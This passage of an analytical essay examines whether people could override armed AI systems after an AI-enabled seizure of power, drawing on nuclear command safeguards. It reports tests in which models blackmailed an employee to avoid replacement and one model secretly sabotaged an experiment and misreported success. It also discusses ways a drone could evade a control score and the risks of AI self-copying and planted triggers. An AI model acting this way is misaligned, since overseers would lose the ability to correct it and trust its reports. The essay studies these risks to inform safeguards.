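In the last row, cooperation produces no more than the two sides could get separately. If *e* rose any further, the machines would have no reason to deal with her.

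The human force raises her share from 55 to 80 points even if it never fights, so she should be willing to give up as many as 25 points to keep it. Someone who saw only that the force had done nothing for ten years would miss this value.

Her fallback matters more if she is a poor negotiator. If the machines could take 90 per cent of the gains from cooperation instead of half, she would receive 64 with the strong human force and 19 without it.

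The machines would sensibly demand something that improves their position in the next round. Commanders at Samarra asked for pay and land, but an AI might ask the president to withdraw the soldiers from the charging depots. If that reduced *r* from 60 to 10, she would eventually lose 25 points, though the withdrawal might look like a saving at the time.

Foreign rivals can also reduce *r*. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a military that gave up AI would be outmatched. If so, a president with enough soldiers to defeat her robots might still give in because she needed the robots to deter a neighbour.

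### Does an AI want anything?

The bargaining model requires the machines to act as if they prefer some outcomes to others. An AI with no lasting preferences might still fail or disobey, but it would have nothing to demand. Perrault and Wilder say that it is unclear what today's models want and that researchers should not assume they respond to incentives as people do.

The best-known evidence that a model might resist replacement comes from tests Anthropic ran in 2025. Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant in a fictional company, learned from simulated emails that another model would soon replace it and that the employee responsible was having an affair. It could accept the replacement, but in 96 per cent of runs it threatened to reveal the affair, Bölling reports in *Anthropic finds answer*. The rate was 95 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Anthropic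 stressed that the scenario was highly contrived.

The threats were small-scale examples of hold-up, since each model used something it could withhold to demand that people keep it running. They are weaker evidence of a lasting wish to survive, because a model that had learned from stories how a cornered AI behaves might write the same email. Anthropic blames the behavior on internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving.

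Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has avoided blackmail in this test. Earlier safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and not prepared the models to act on their own with software tools. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding explanations of the values behind the good behaviour reduced misbehaviour to 3 per cent. Anthropic achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of examples in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma.

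This is good evidence that developers can remove a particular misbehaviour, and some evidence that the improvement carries over to other situations. But passing one test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

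In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in models from six developers. In one simulation, a model working at an AI company objected to an experiment that might remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. In one run it secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted the change only when a manager asked detailed questions. Most of the other models sometimes interfered without permission but told the team. The researchers were searching for failures and ran each model only 20 times, so the results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

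Hidden sabotage may be a greater danger to a ruler than blackmail. An AI that makes a demand reveals that it disagrees and gives her something to negotiate over. If it secretly sabotages an order instead, it can get its way without bargaining, and she may blame a faulty robot or a careless engineer. The hold-up model therefore covers only disagreements she can see.

### Chips, power and the people who supply them

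The machines' fallback *e* depends on how long they could keep working without human help. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes how heavily advanced AI depends on hardware and infrastructure. One company dominates the supply of the best chips, and another makes them using equipment from still other companies. The largest models run in huge data centres that need a great deal of power and cooling.

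Some of these needs give people leverage much faster than others. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that power over a bottleneck depends partly on inventories and the time needed to build new capacity. A robot might stop within hours of losing electricity, but it can keep working without new chips until its old ones fail. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year, about four-fifths would still work after four years. Threatening to cut off chips would therefore be useful in a long dispute, but almost useless when robots were surrounding the parliament.

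The people who run the power stations and factories, or their governments, also hold the leverage, and they may not use it for the ruler. Workers might keep working because the machines paid them or deceived them with forged orders.

AI's dependence on people could also decline. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers whether AI could eventually build its own industry in space, and calls dependence on human-controlled resources "neither binary nor permanent". It expects such a project to take decades or even a century, but each repair or mining job that machines learned to do on Earth would also increase *e*, as would AI that needed less computing power. Anthropic says its experiments suggest that small models may be only months from being able to copy themselves onto devices such as smart televisions. Such copies would be hard to eliminate, though they could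 not repair robots or guard a depot by themselves.

In 2026, people still ran almost all of this supply chain, so *e* was very low for any AI system that broke with humans completely. A faction would be unwise to assume this will last when deciding whether to dismiss people who might take ten years to replace.

### Is obedience after a coup a good sign?

A faction might hope to learn its machines' aims by watching what they do with power. In an online discussion of Forethought's report, Finnveden argued that the risk of an AI takeover would be much lower after a successful AI-enabled coup. The leader would have made it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, so if his AI systems handed it to him instead, alignment was probably going well. The coup would also end the race to develop AI within that country.

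Another participant disagreed. A misaligned AI that found it convenient to take over through a human leader might still find him useful afterward, and keep him until it had gathered more power. The international race could also continue. Finnveden replied that a country with a large lead in AI could probably end that race too, but he accepted that his argument failed if the race was close. He also accepted that an AI certain to prevail eventually might keep a leader who believed himself in charge, because this helped it deal with other countries. They might disagree about whether to call this a human takeover or an AI takeover, but the danger would be the same.

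The disagreement depends on how often a misaligned AI would hand power back. Suppose the leader initially thinks his AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned one would certainly return power. If only one misaligned AI in ten would also return it, getting power back should raise his confidence that his AI is aligned to about 91 per cent. If nine in ten would, his confidence should rise only to about 53 per cent.

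The second participant also thought that a successful coup would be evidence of poor alignment in general, because people who had failed to prevent something almost nobody wanted, despite having measures such as alignment audits, had probably neglected basic alignment work too. If the leader therefore started with only 20 per cent confidence, seeing the AI obey would raise it to about 71 per cent in the more favourable case and 22 per cent in the less favourable one.

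Finnveden's argument is sound if a misaligned AI would have taken the first opportunity to rule openly. It is much weaker if the AI still needed people to run power stations, or needed foreign governments to recognise the regime, because waiting would serve its aims. Obedience is therefore least informative while *e* is low, which is also when the ruler has the most bargaining power. Years of obedience after the machines could manage without her would be much better evidence that they were aligned, but if they then stopped obeying, she would have nothing left to bargain with.

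## Safeguards borrowed from nuclear command, and signs that override is still possible

A leader who cannot learn her machines' aims by watching them obey can still try to limit the damage if they stop obeying. Nuclear-armed states have long faced a similar problem, because a handful of people control enough force to destroy a country. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for Forethought, Torges (2026) sorts those states' safeguards into three groups and considers how each would work in an automated army. He thinks the worst version of the problem is still years away but early forms of the technology are already in service.

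### How automation creates a single point of failure

An army turns one general order into thousands of specific ones. When a commander orders an island taken and held, officers further down work out courses for the ships and targets for the guns. Officers seldom question or refuse orders, because an army could not fight if they did so daily. But if a traitor or an impostor starts giving orders, many people are in a position to question or refuse them.

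Torges describes how machines could replace these people layer by layer. In the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs several drones, which replace human wingmen who might have hesitated. A drone mothership could then replace the crewed aircraft and direct a whole swarm. If every layer is automated this way, one person remains at the top of a network that carries out any order it receives. Anyone who captures that position by hacking or a coup controls the entire force, and a misaligned system just below the top could take control of most of it.

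The danger grows well before AI replaces every officer. If 1,000 officers each command 20 robots, a plotter who wants half of the 20,000 robots has to win over 500 people. If four AI systems each command 5,000, he has to compromise two systems. The danger can also arise if a government keeps its human army but adds an automated one strong enough to defeat it.

The Pentagon describes its programme for linking sensors and weapons as a distributed network that can survive the loss of any one link. Torges replies that this confuses two kinds of resilience. Multiple message routes help when an enemy destroys some of them, but they don't stop whoever controls the command system from directing everything connected to it.

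### Integrity of command: only genuine orders

American nuclear weapons have electronic locks, called Permissive Action Links, that keep a warhead from arming without the right code. The president proves his identity with another set of codes. Robots in an automated army could similarly accept only orders that carry a cryptographic signature, which nobody can produce without a secret key. The army would also have to guard the keys, protect the software and vet the people who handle them.

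One important difference from nuclear command is that a launch order travels unchanged from the president to the crew, so the crew can check that it came from him. To carry out an order to take an island, a system in the middle has to write new orders for each ship and sign them with its own key. Those orders will still pass every check if the system is misaligned.

Torges lists integrity of command among the protections against misaligned AI, but his detailed argument supports only the weaker claim that signatures can stop a misaligned system from commanding machines that do not recognise its key. The system could still misuse the authority it already has, and Torges acknowledges that preventing this is an unsolved problem.

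A faction would probably adopt these measures eagerly, since they keep rivals and foreign hackers from taking over its robots without reducing the leader's power. But they could not replace a fallback force, because signatures have no effect on a robot that ignores them, and a robot with hands and tools, unlike a warhead, might be able to remove a lock.

A more helpful nuclear practice might be the rule that bombers launched on warning of an attack returned to base unless they received an authenticated order to strike. A faction could likewise build robots that shut down unless a person renewed their permission each day. A simple timer that the robots could not reach or alter would work even if their software was misaligned. But an enemy could then disable the force by jamming the renewal signal. Torges suggests different defaults for different actions, so that when communications fail, the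 robots stop escalating but continue defending. That would keep the force useful, but a disobedient machine could continue fighting by classifying its actions as defence.

### Containment: one failure reaches only part of the force

Containment has two parts. The first is to divide the force so that no single system below the top can command all of it. One system might control ground robots and another aircraft, or each might have its own region. Orders could carry limits on place, time and type of target. The people who command the robots could also be denied access to the software, much as some nuclear arrangements give one institution custody of the weapons and another the authority to launch them.

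A faction has good reason to divide its force in this way, because the leader can hold every key and give up no authority. But a seamlessly connected force fights better, so Torges expects militaries to accept divisions in some cases and abandon them in others. The law may not stop them from removing these divisions. In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Davidson imagines a fully automated American military in which thousands of officers share command. An AI receives a lawful order to merge their authority into one terminal, from which a thief could direct the entire force. Torges likewise finds no legal barrier to an American president centralising command.

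Dividing the robots among several commanding systems works well against one bad commanding system. If four systems each control 5,000 robots and one turns against the leader, the other 15,000 robots will not accept its orders and can fight its units. Division helps much less against a common failure, because robots that share a flawed model could disobey without receiving an order. Location also matters, because the 5,000 robots stationed in the capital could seize the leader before the rest arrived.

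The second part of containment addresses the shared flaw by using different models from different suppliers, with separate staff and channels for updates. Torges notes that nuclear weapons offer no precedent for this because they do not share a layer of software. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that an enemy might also plant a hidden trigger in a model. If every robot ran that model, one act of sabotage could turn the whole army against its own side.

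Using a variety of models comes closest among Torges's safeguards to replacing a human fallback force, because the machines that still obeyed could fight the ones that did not. The protection this gives depends on whether different models fail independently.

### Do different models fail together?

Most of the evidence comes from comparing the mistakes of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a test with four options per question, models choosing randomly among the wrong answers would agree about 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a faction that buys the best model from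 each of several suppliers may still end up with models that make the same mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar architectures and similar use of human feedback. Some of the correlation also comes from how error is measured, because two forecasters who independently give an event a 30 per cent chance make the same error whether or not the event happens.

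*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this point more generally. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if neither has influenced the other. How similar two models seem therefore depends on how much agreement researchers would expect between independent models.

Copies of one model are much closer to a single decision-maker than their number suggests. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies had an average error correlation of about 0.68. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters they were worth, where *N* is the number of copies and *ρ* the correlation:

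*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) = 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4.

A market of ten such agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than one agent alone (70.2 per cent). When the researchers told some agents to bet against the truth, the errors of those agents and the others moved in opposite directions. But giving copies conflicting orders is a weak way to divide them once they have stopped following instructions.

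Counting suppliers is a poor substitute for testing the models against one another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers or model families may overstate real variety, and recommends checking any measure of variety against actual failures. Greater variety may be possible, since *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that make different predictions, though ordinary training often fails to produce them.

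None of these studies measured disobedience, and how similarly two models answer exam questions may not show whether they share aims or a tendency to resist replacement. The studies do show that separate brand names are weak evidence that two models are independent.

An invented example shows how much a shared flaw matters. Suppose a faction divides its robots into four equal units, each with its own model and a 5 per cent chance of disobeying. The faction has no human force, so it loses if three or more units disobey at once. If the units are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 2,000. Now suppose that a fifth of each unit's risk comes from a flaw that all four models share. The chance rises to about 1 in 100. That is lower than the 1 in 20 risk with a single model, but far higher than the faction would estimate if it assumed that models from different suppliers fail independently.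 A human force has its own weaknesses, but it would not share a flaw in the models' training.

### Soundness of command: a check on the top

The third group of safeguards protects against bad orders from the highest authority, such as by requiring several people to agree. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine, B-59, lost contact with Moscow while American ships were dropping depth charges around it. Three senior officers had to approve the use of its nuclear torpedo, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Robots could likewise carry out certain orders only if several people have signed them.

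Leaders rarely accept such a limit. The US president can order a nuclear strike alone, and Torges reports that every attempt to require a second approval has failed. He thinks the same is true of nearly all other nuclear states, with Israel reportedly an exception. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorise a launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Torges is more hopeful about limits on robots used at home, because legislators have a strong interest in stopping one person from using them to overturn the constitution. American law already requires the defence secretary and the attorney general to agree before the military responds to some domestic emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction.

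A faction with several leaders might adopt the rule for a similar reason. If five officers seized power together, each would fear that another might turn the robots on him. Requiring three signatures would protect them all. The rule would probably last until one of them was strong enough to abolish it.

The other method is to let subordinates refuse. Torges distinguishes refusing an order because it is unlawful from questioning it because the facts look wrong. The US Air Force removed Major Harold Hering from missile duty after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. General John Hyten later said publicly that he would refuse an illegal nuclear order, apparently without consequences. Checks on facts meet less resistance. American practice requires two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before leaders confer on whether to launch. An armed robot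 could similarly request confirmation if its own sensors showed that a target was friendly.

A faction seizing power illegally would not want robots that refused unlawful orders. Even a lawful government would have trouble specifying who decides what is lawful. In another of Davidson's scenarios, a general orders an AI to send his automated corps into Washington and supplies an official legal opinion approving the deployment. The AI finds the reasoning unsound but does not know that the opinion came from an associate of the general. It may assist a coup if it defers to the lawyers, but refusing would put its own judgement above theirs.

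Neither method does much against misaligned AI. Requiring several signatures restrains the people who give orders, but not a machine that disobeys them. Training machines to refuse some orders also makes disobedience harder to recognise, since any refusal could be the safeguard working as intended. A fallback force would still be necessary.

Torges recommends making safeguards hard to remove, by preferring hardware to software and statutes to policies, and putting each safeguard under the control of someone other than the person it restrains. A faction could build the hardware, but it would find an independent custodian much harder to provide, because it has usually removed anyone with enough power to be one.

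### Eight signs to watch

If technical safeguards cannot replace people, a faction needs to know whether the people it has kept could still override the machines. It can tell from some signs, but not from whether the machines obey.

| Sign | What to measure | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable human force | Soldiers and police who could fight within days without AI, compared with armed machines | They are the means of overriding machines by force | Payrolls can include absentees, as at Mosul, and real soldiers may stand aside |
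| Human hands on power, fuel, ammunition and launch | Share of sites and launch controls that people can operate or shut by hand | Closing a depot can disable more machines than fighting them would | Robots may guard the doors, or have supplies elsewhere |
| Information and communications outside the AI | Reports, records and radio links that no AI writes, edits or carries | Leaders must notice disobedience and organise a response | A person may sign a report that an AI drafted |
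| Independent models and suppliers | Models that fail on different tests and have separate makers and update channels | A flaw in one may spare the others | Different brands may share data or a base model |
| People who can retrain or replace the models | Engineers who can do this without help from the model concerned | They may correct a fault before anyone needs force | They may only approve work that AI has done |
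| Unannounced drills without AI | How often people succeed, and how long they take | Skills fade without practice | Commanders may pick easy tasks, and machines may cooperate only in drills |
| Recruits in training | People learning to do the work by hand, compared with those retiring | They determine the size of the future force | Courses may teach only how to supervise machines |
| Rebuild time | Months needed to raise a force that could close the depots, tested by a partial call-up | It shows whether the faction could recover from a mistake | The estimate may assume that the machines do not interfere |

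A faction can especially easily overestimate how much of its information comes from outside the AI. Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that nuclear decision-makers may not realise that AI has shaped what they know. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. A faction could require the same disclosure in reports about its robots.

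Counting suppliers can also overstate how much backup there is. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, recall that the military used Claude through Palantir's Maven system. A list of contracts would show two companies, but the work can stop if either one fails, so the second company is another dependency rather than a backup.

### One faction at three stages

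Suppose a faction of officers and officials rules a country with armed machines. The machines depend on 60 supply sites, each of which can keep an equal share of them running. At first the machines assist human police and soldiers, later they take over most patrols, and finally they do all the work.

| Sign | Machines assist | Machines patrol | Machines alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable soldiers and police | 50,000 | 12,000 | 400 bodyguards |
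| Armed machines | 2,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Supply sites that people can shut | 60 | 38 | 0 |
| Reports from outside the AI | Every district | A third of districts | None |
| Models | 2, unrelated | 3, two with the same base | 1 |
| Engineers who can retrain them | 300 | 120 | 10 |
| Last unannounced drill | Last month, every site shut | 14 months ago, crews failed at 6 of 38 sites | None in five years |
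| Recruits each year | 600 | 100 | 0 |
| Rebuild time | None needed | 10 months | More than 4 years |

In the first stage, the faction could defeat all its machines even if half its soldiers stayed at home. The one bad sign is that recruitment is too low to replace the soldiers who retire. If careers last 25 years, about 2,000 of the 50,000 retire each year and only 600 recruits join, so the force will shrink even if no one is dismissed.

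The second stage is much harder to judge. If each soldier is a match for one machine, the faction can tolerate disobedience by up to 70 per cent of the machines. If all 30,000 disobey, the result depends on how many supply sites the faction can shut, since each site keeps 500 machines running. Shutting 38 sites would leave 11,000 machines in action against 12,000 people, so in theory the faction could still win. But the crews failed at six sites in the last drill. With only 32 shut, 14,000 machines would keep running and the faction would probably lose.

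The easiest remedy is to retrain those six crews, which might take weeks. Making up the difference with soldiers would require more than 2,000. The increase from two models to three is misleading because it added little independence. The ten-month rebuild time looks manageable only if the machines would need longer than that to seize the remaining sites.

By the last stage, the faction controls the machines only in name. They have obeyed every order so far, but it has no means of forcing them to. Its bodyguards might stop an assassin but could not close a depot, and it would have to train recruits for a new force in a country the machines patrol.

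### Who could see the signs from outside

A foreign government might want to know whether the leader can still override his robots before relying on his promise to withdraw them from a border. Satellite images can show whether barracks and training grounds are still in use, and give a rough count of large machines. Suppliers know which models they have sold and who updates them. Former soldiers know whether recruitment has stopped, and electricity workers know who holds the keys to a substation.

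Outsiders would find it much harder to judge quality. They could photograph a thousand recruits without learning whether the course covered anything beyond supervising machines. They could learn almost nothing about private radio networks, engineers' skills or the results of drills unless someone inside talked.

Torges recommends regular reporting on military AI and legal protection for whistleblowers, because control may become concentrated in small steps that each look safe. Much of what the public knows about the weaknesses of nuclear command came from insiders, many of whom faced prosecution. A faction would have good reasons to keep its own figures secret, since the machines could read a published list of hand-operated depots and the list would help rivals plan an attack.

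Governments might agree to exchange some figures, since none of them wants to lose control of its own army. But without a shared vocabulary, two governments could both report that their weapons were under human control and mean different things. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, call for a common way to talk about military AI across services and countries.

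### Other ways of measuring human control

Many proposals focus on whether a person takes part in each decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal decisions. It argues that autonomy is most useful when combat is fast or communications fail, which is also when AI is most fragile and no human can step in.

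The number of human approvals would be a poor measure of human involvement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that someone who approves a thousand targets in a day is only rubber-stamping them. An eight-hour shift would leave less than 29 seconds for each. The Center contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who had a single warning of a missile attack to consider, had time to doubt it, and correctly dismissed it as false.

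Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* takes nearly the opposite view, that people control a system mainly through its design. It argues that a well-designed system can apply legal and ethical rules more consistently than one person under pressure, and that human oversight in the moment cannot reliably make up for a bad design. The argument is persuasive about hurried approvals. But if supervisors cannot make up for a bad design, that is also a reason to keep people outside the system who can shut it down. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, would judge how well people and AI adapt together instead of how reliable the model is alone. Unannounced drills would test part of this, though they would also have to show what the people could do without the AI.

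The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for new safety reviews in every country that has nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) recommends international agreements to turn the principle of human launch authority into working safeguards. Both proposals would examine the arrangements around a decision as well as the person who makes it, which is closer to what a faction would need.

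The most detailed measure is the Control Quality Score that Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes for military AI agents. It combines six measurements, each between 0 and 1:

- how closely the system's reading of its instructions matches the operator's
- how much its behaviour changes after a correction
- how closely its beliefs match the operator's
- how much remains of its budget for actions that are hard to undo
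- how recently it and the operator exchanged updates
- what share of a group of machines is responding consistently

The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another. Below 0.6, the system may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2, it must stop acting autonomously.

Sahoo illustrates the score with an imaginary mission by eight surveillance drones. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds them false sensor data, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the false target. One acknowledges the order but makes only 40 per cent of the intended change, and the score drops to 0.58, which triggers the restrictions. The commander resets some of the drone's beliefs, and the score recovers to 0.86 by the 45th minute.

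The example also shows that a drone might avoid the restrictions by misreporting its beliefs. Under Sahoo's formula, the drone's partial disobedience scored 0.67, which was too high to trigger the restrictions. The score fell below 0.6 only because the drone's beliefs had moved too far from the commander's.

Sahoo would also send each system small, harmless corrections that look like routine commands, to see whether it obeys. This could catch a system that is drifting out of control, but would be less useful against a misaligned one that obeyed every minor correction and refused only an order to shut down. More fundamentally, the score measures how well machines respond to people, but not whether people could do anything if the machines stopped responding, so all 40,000 machines in the last stage of the invented faction might score close to 1.
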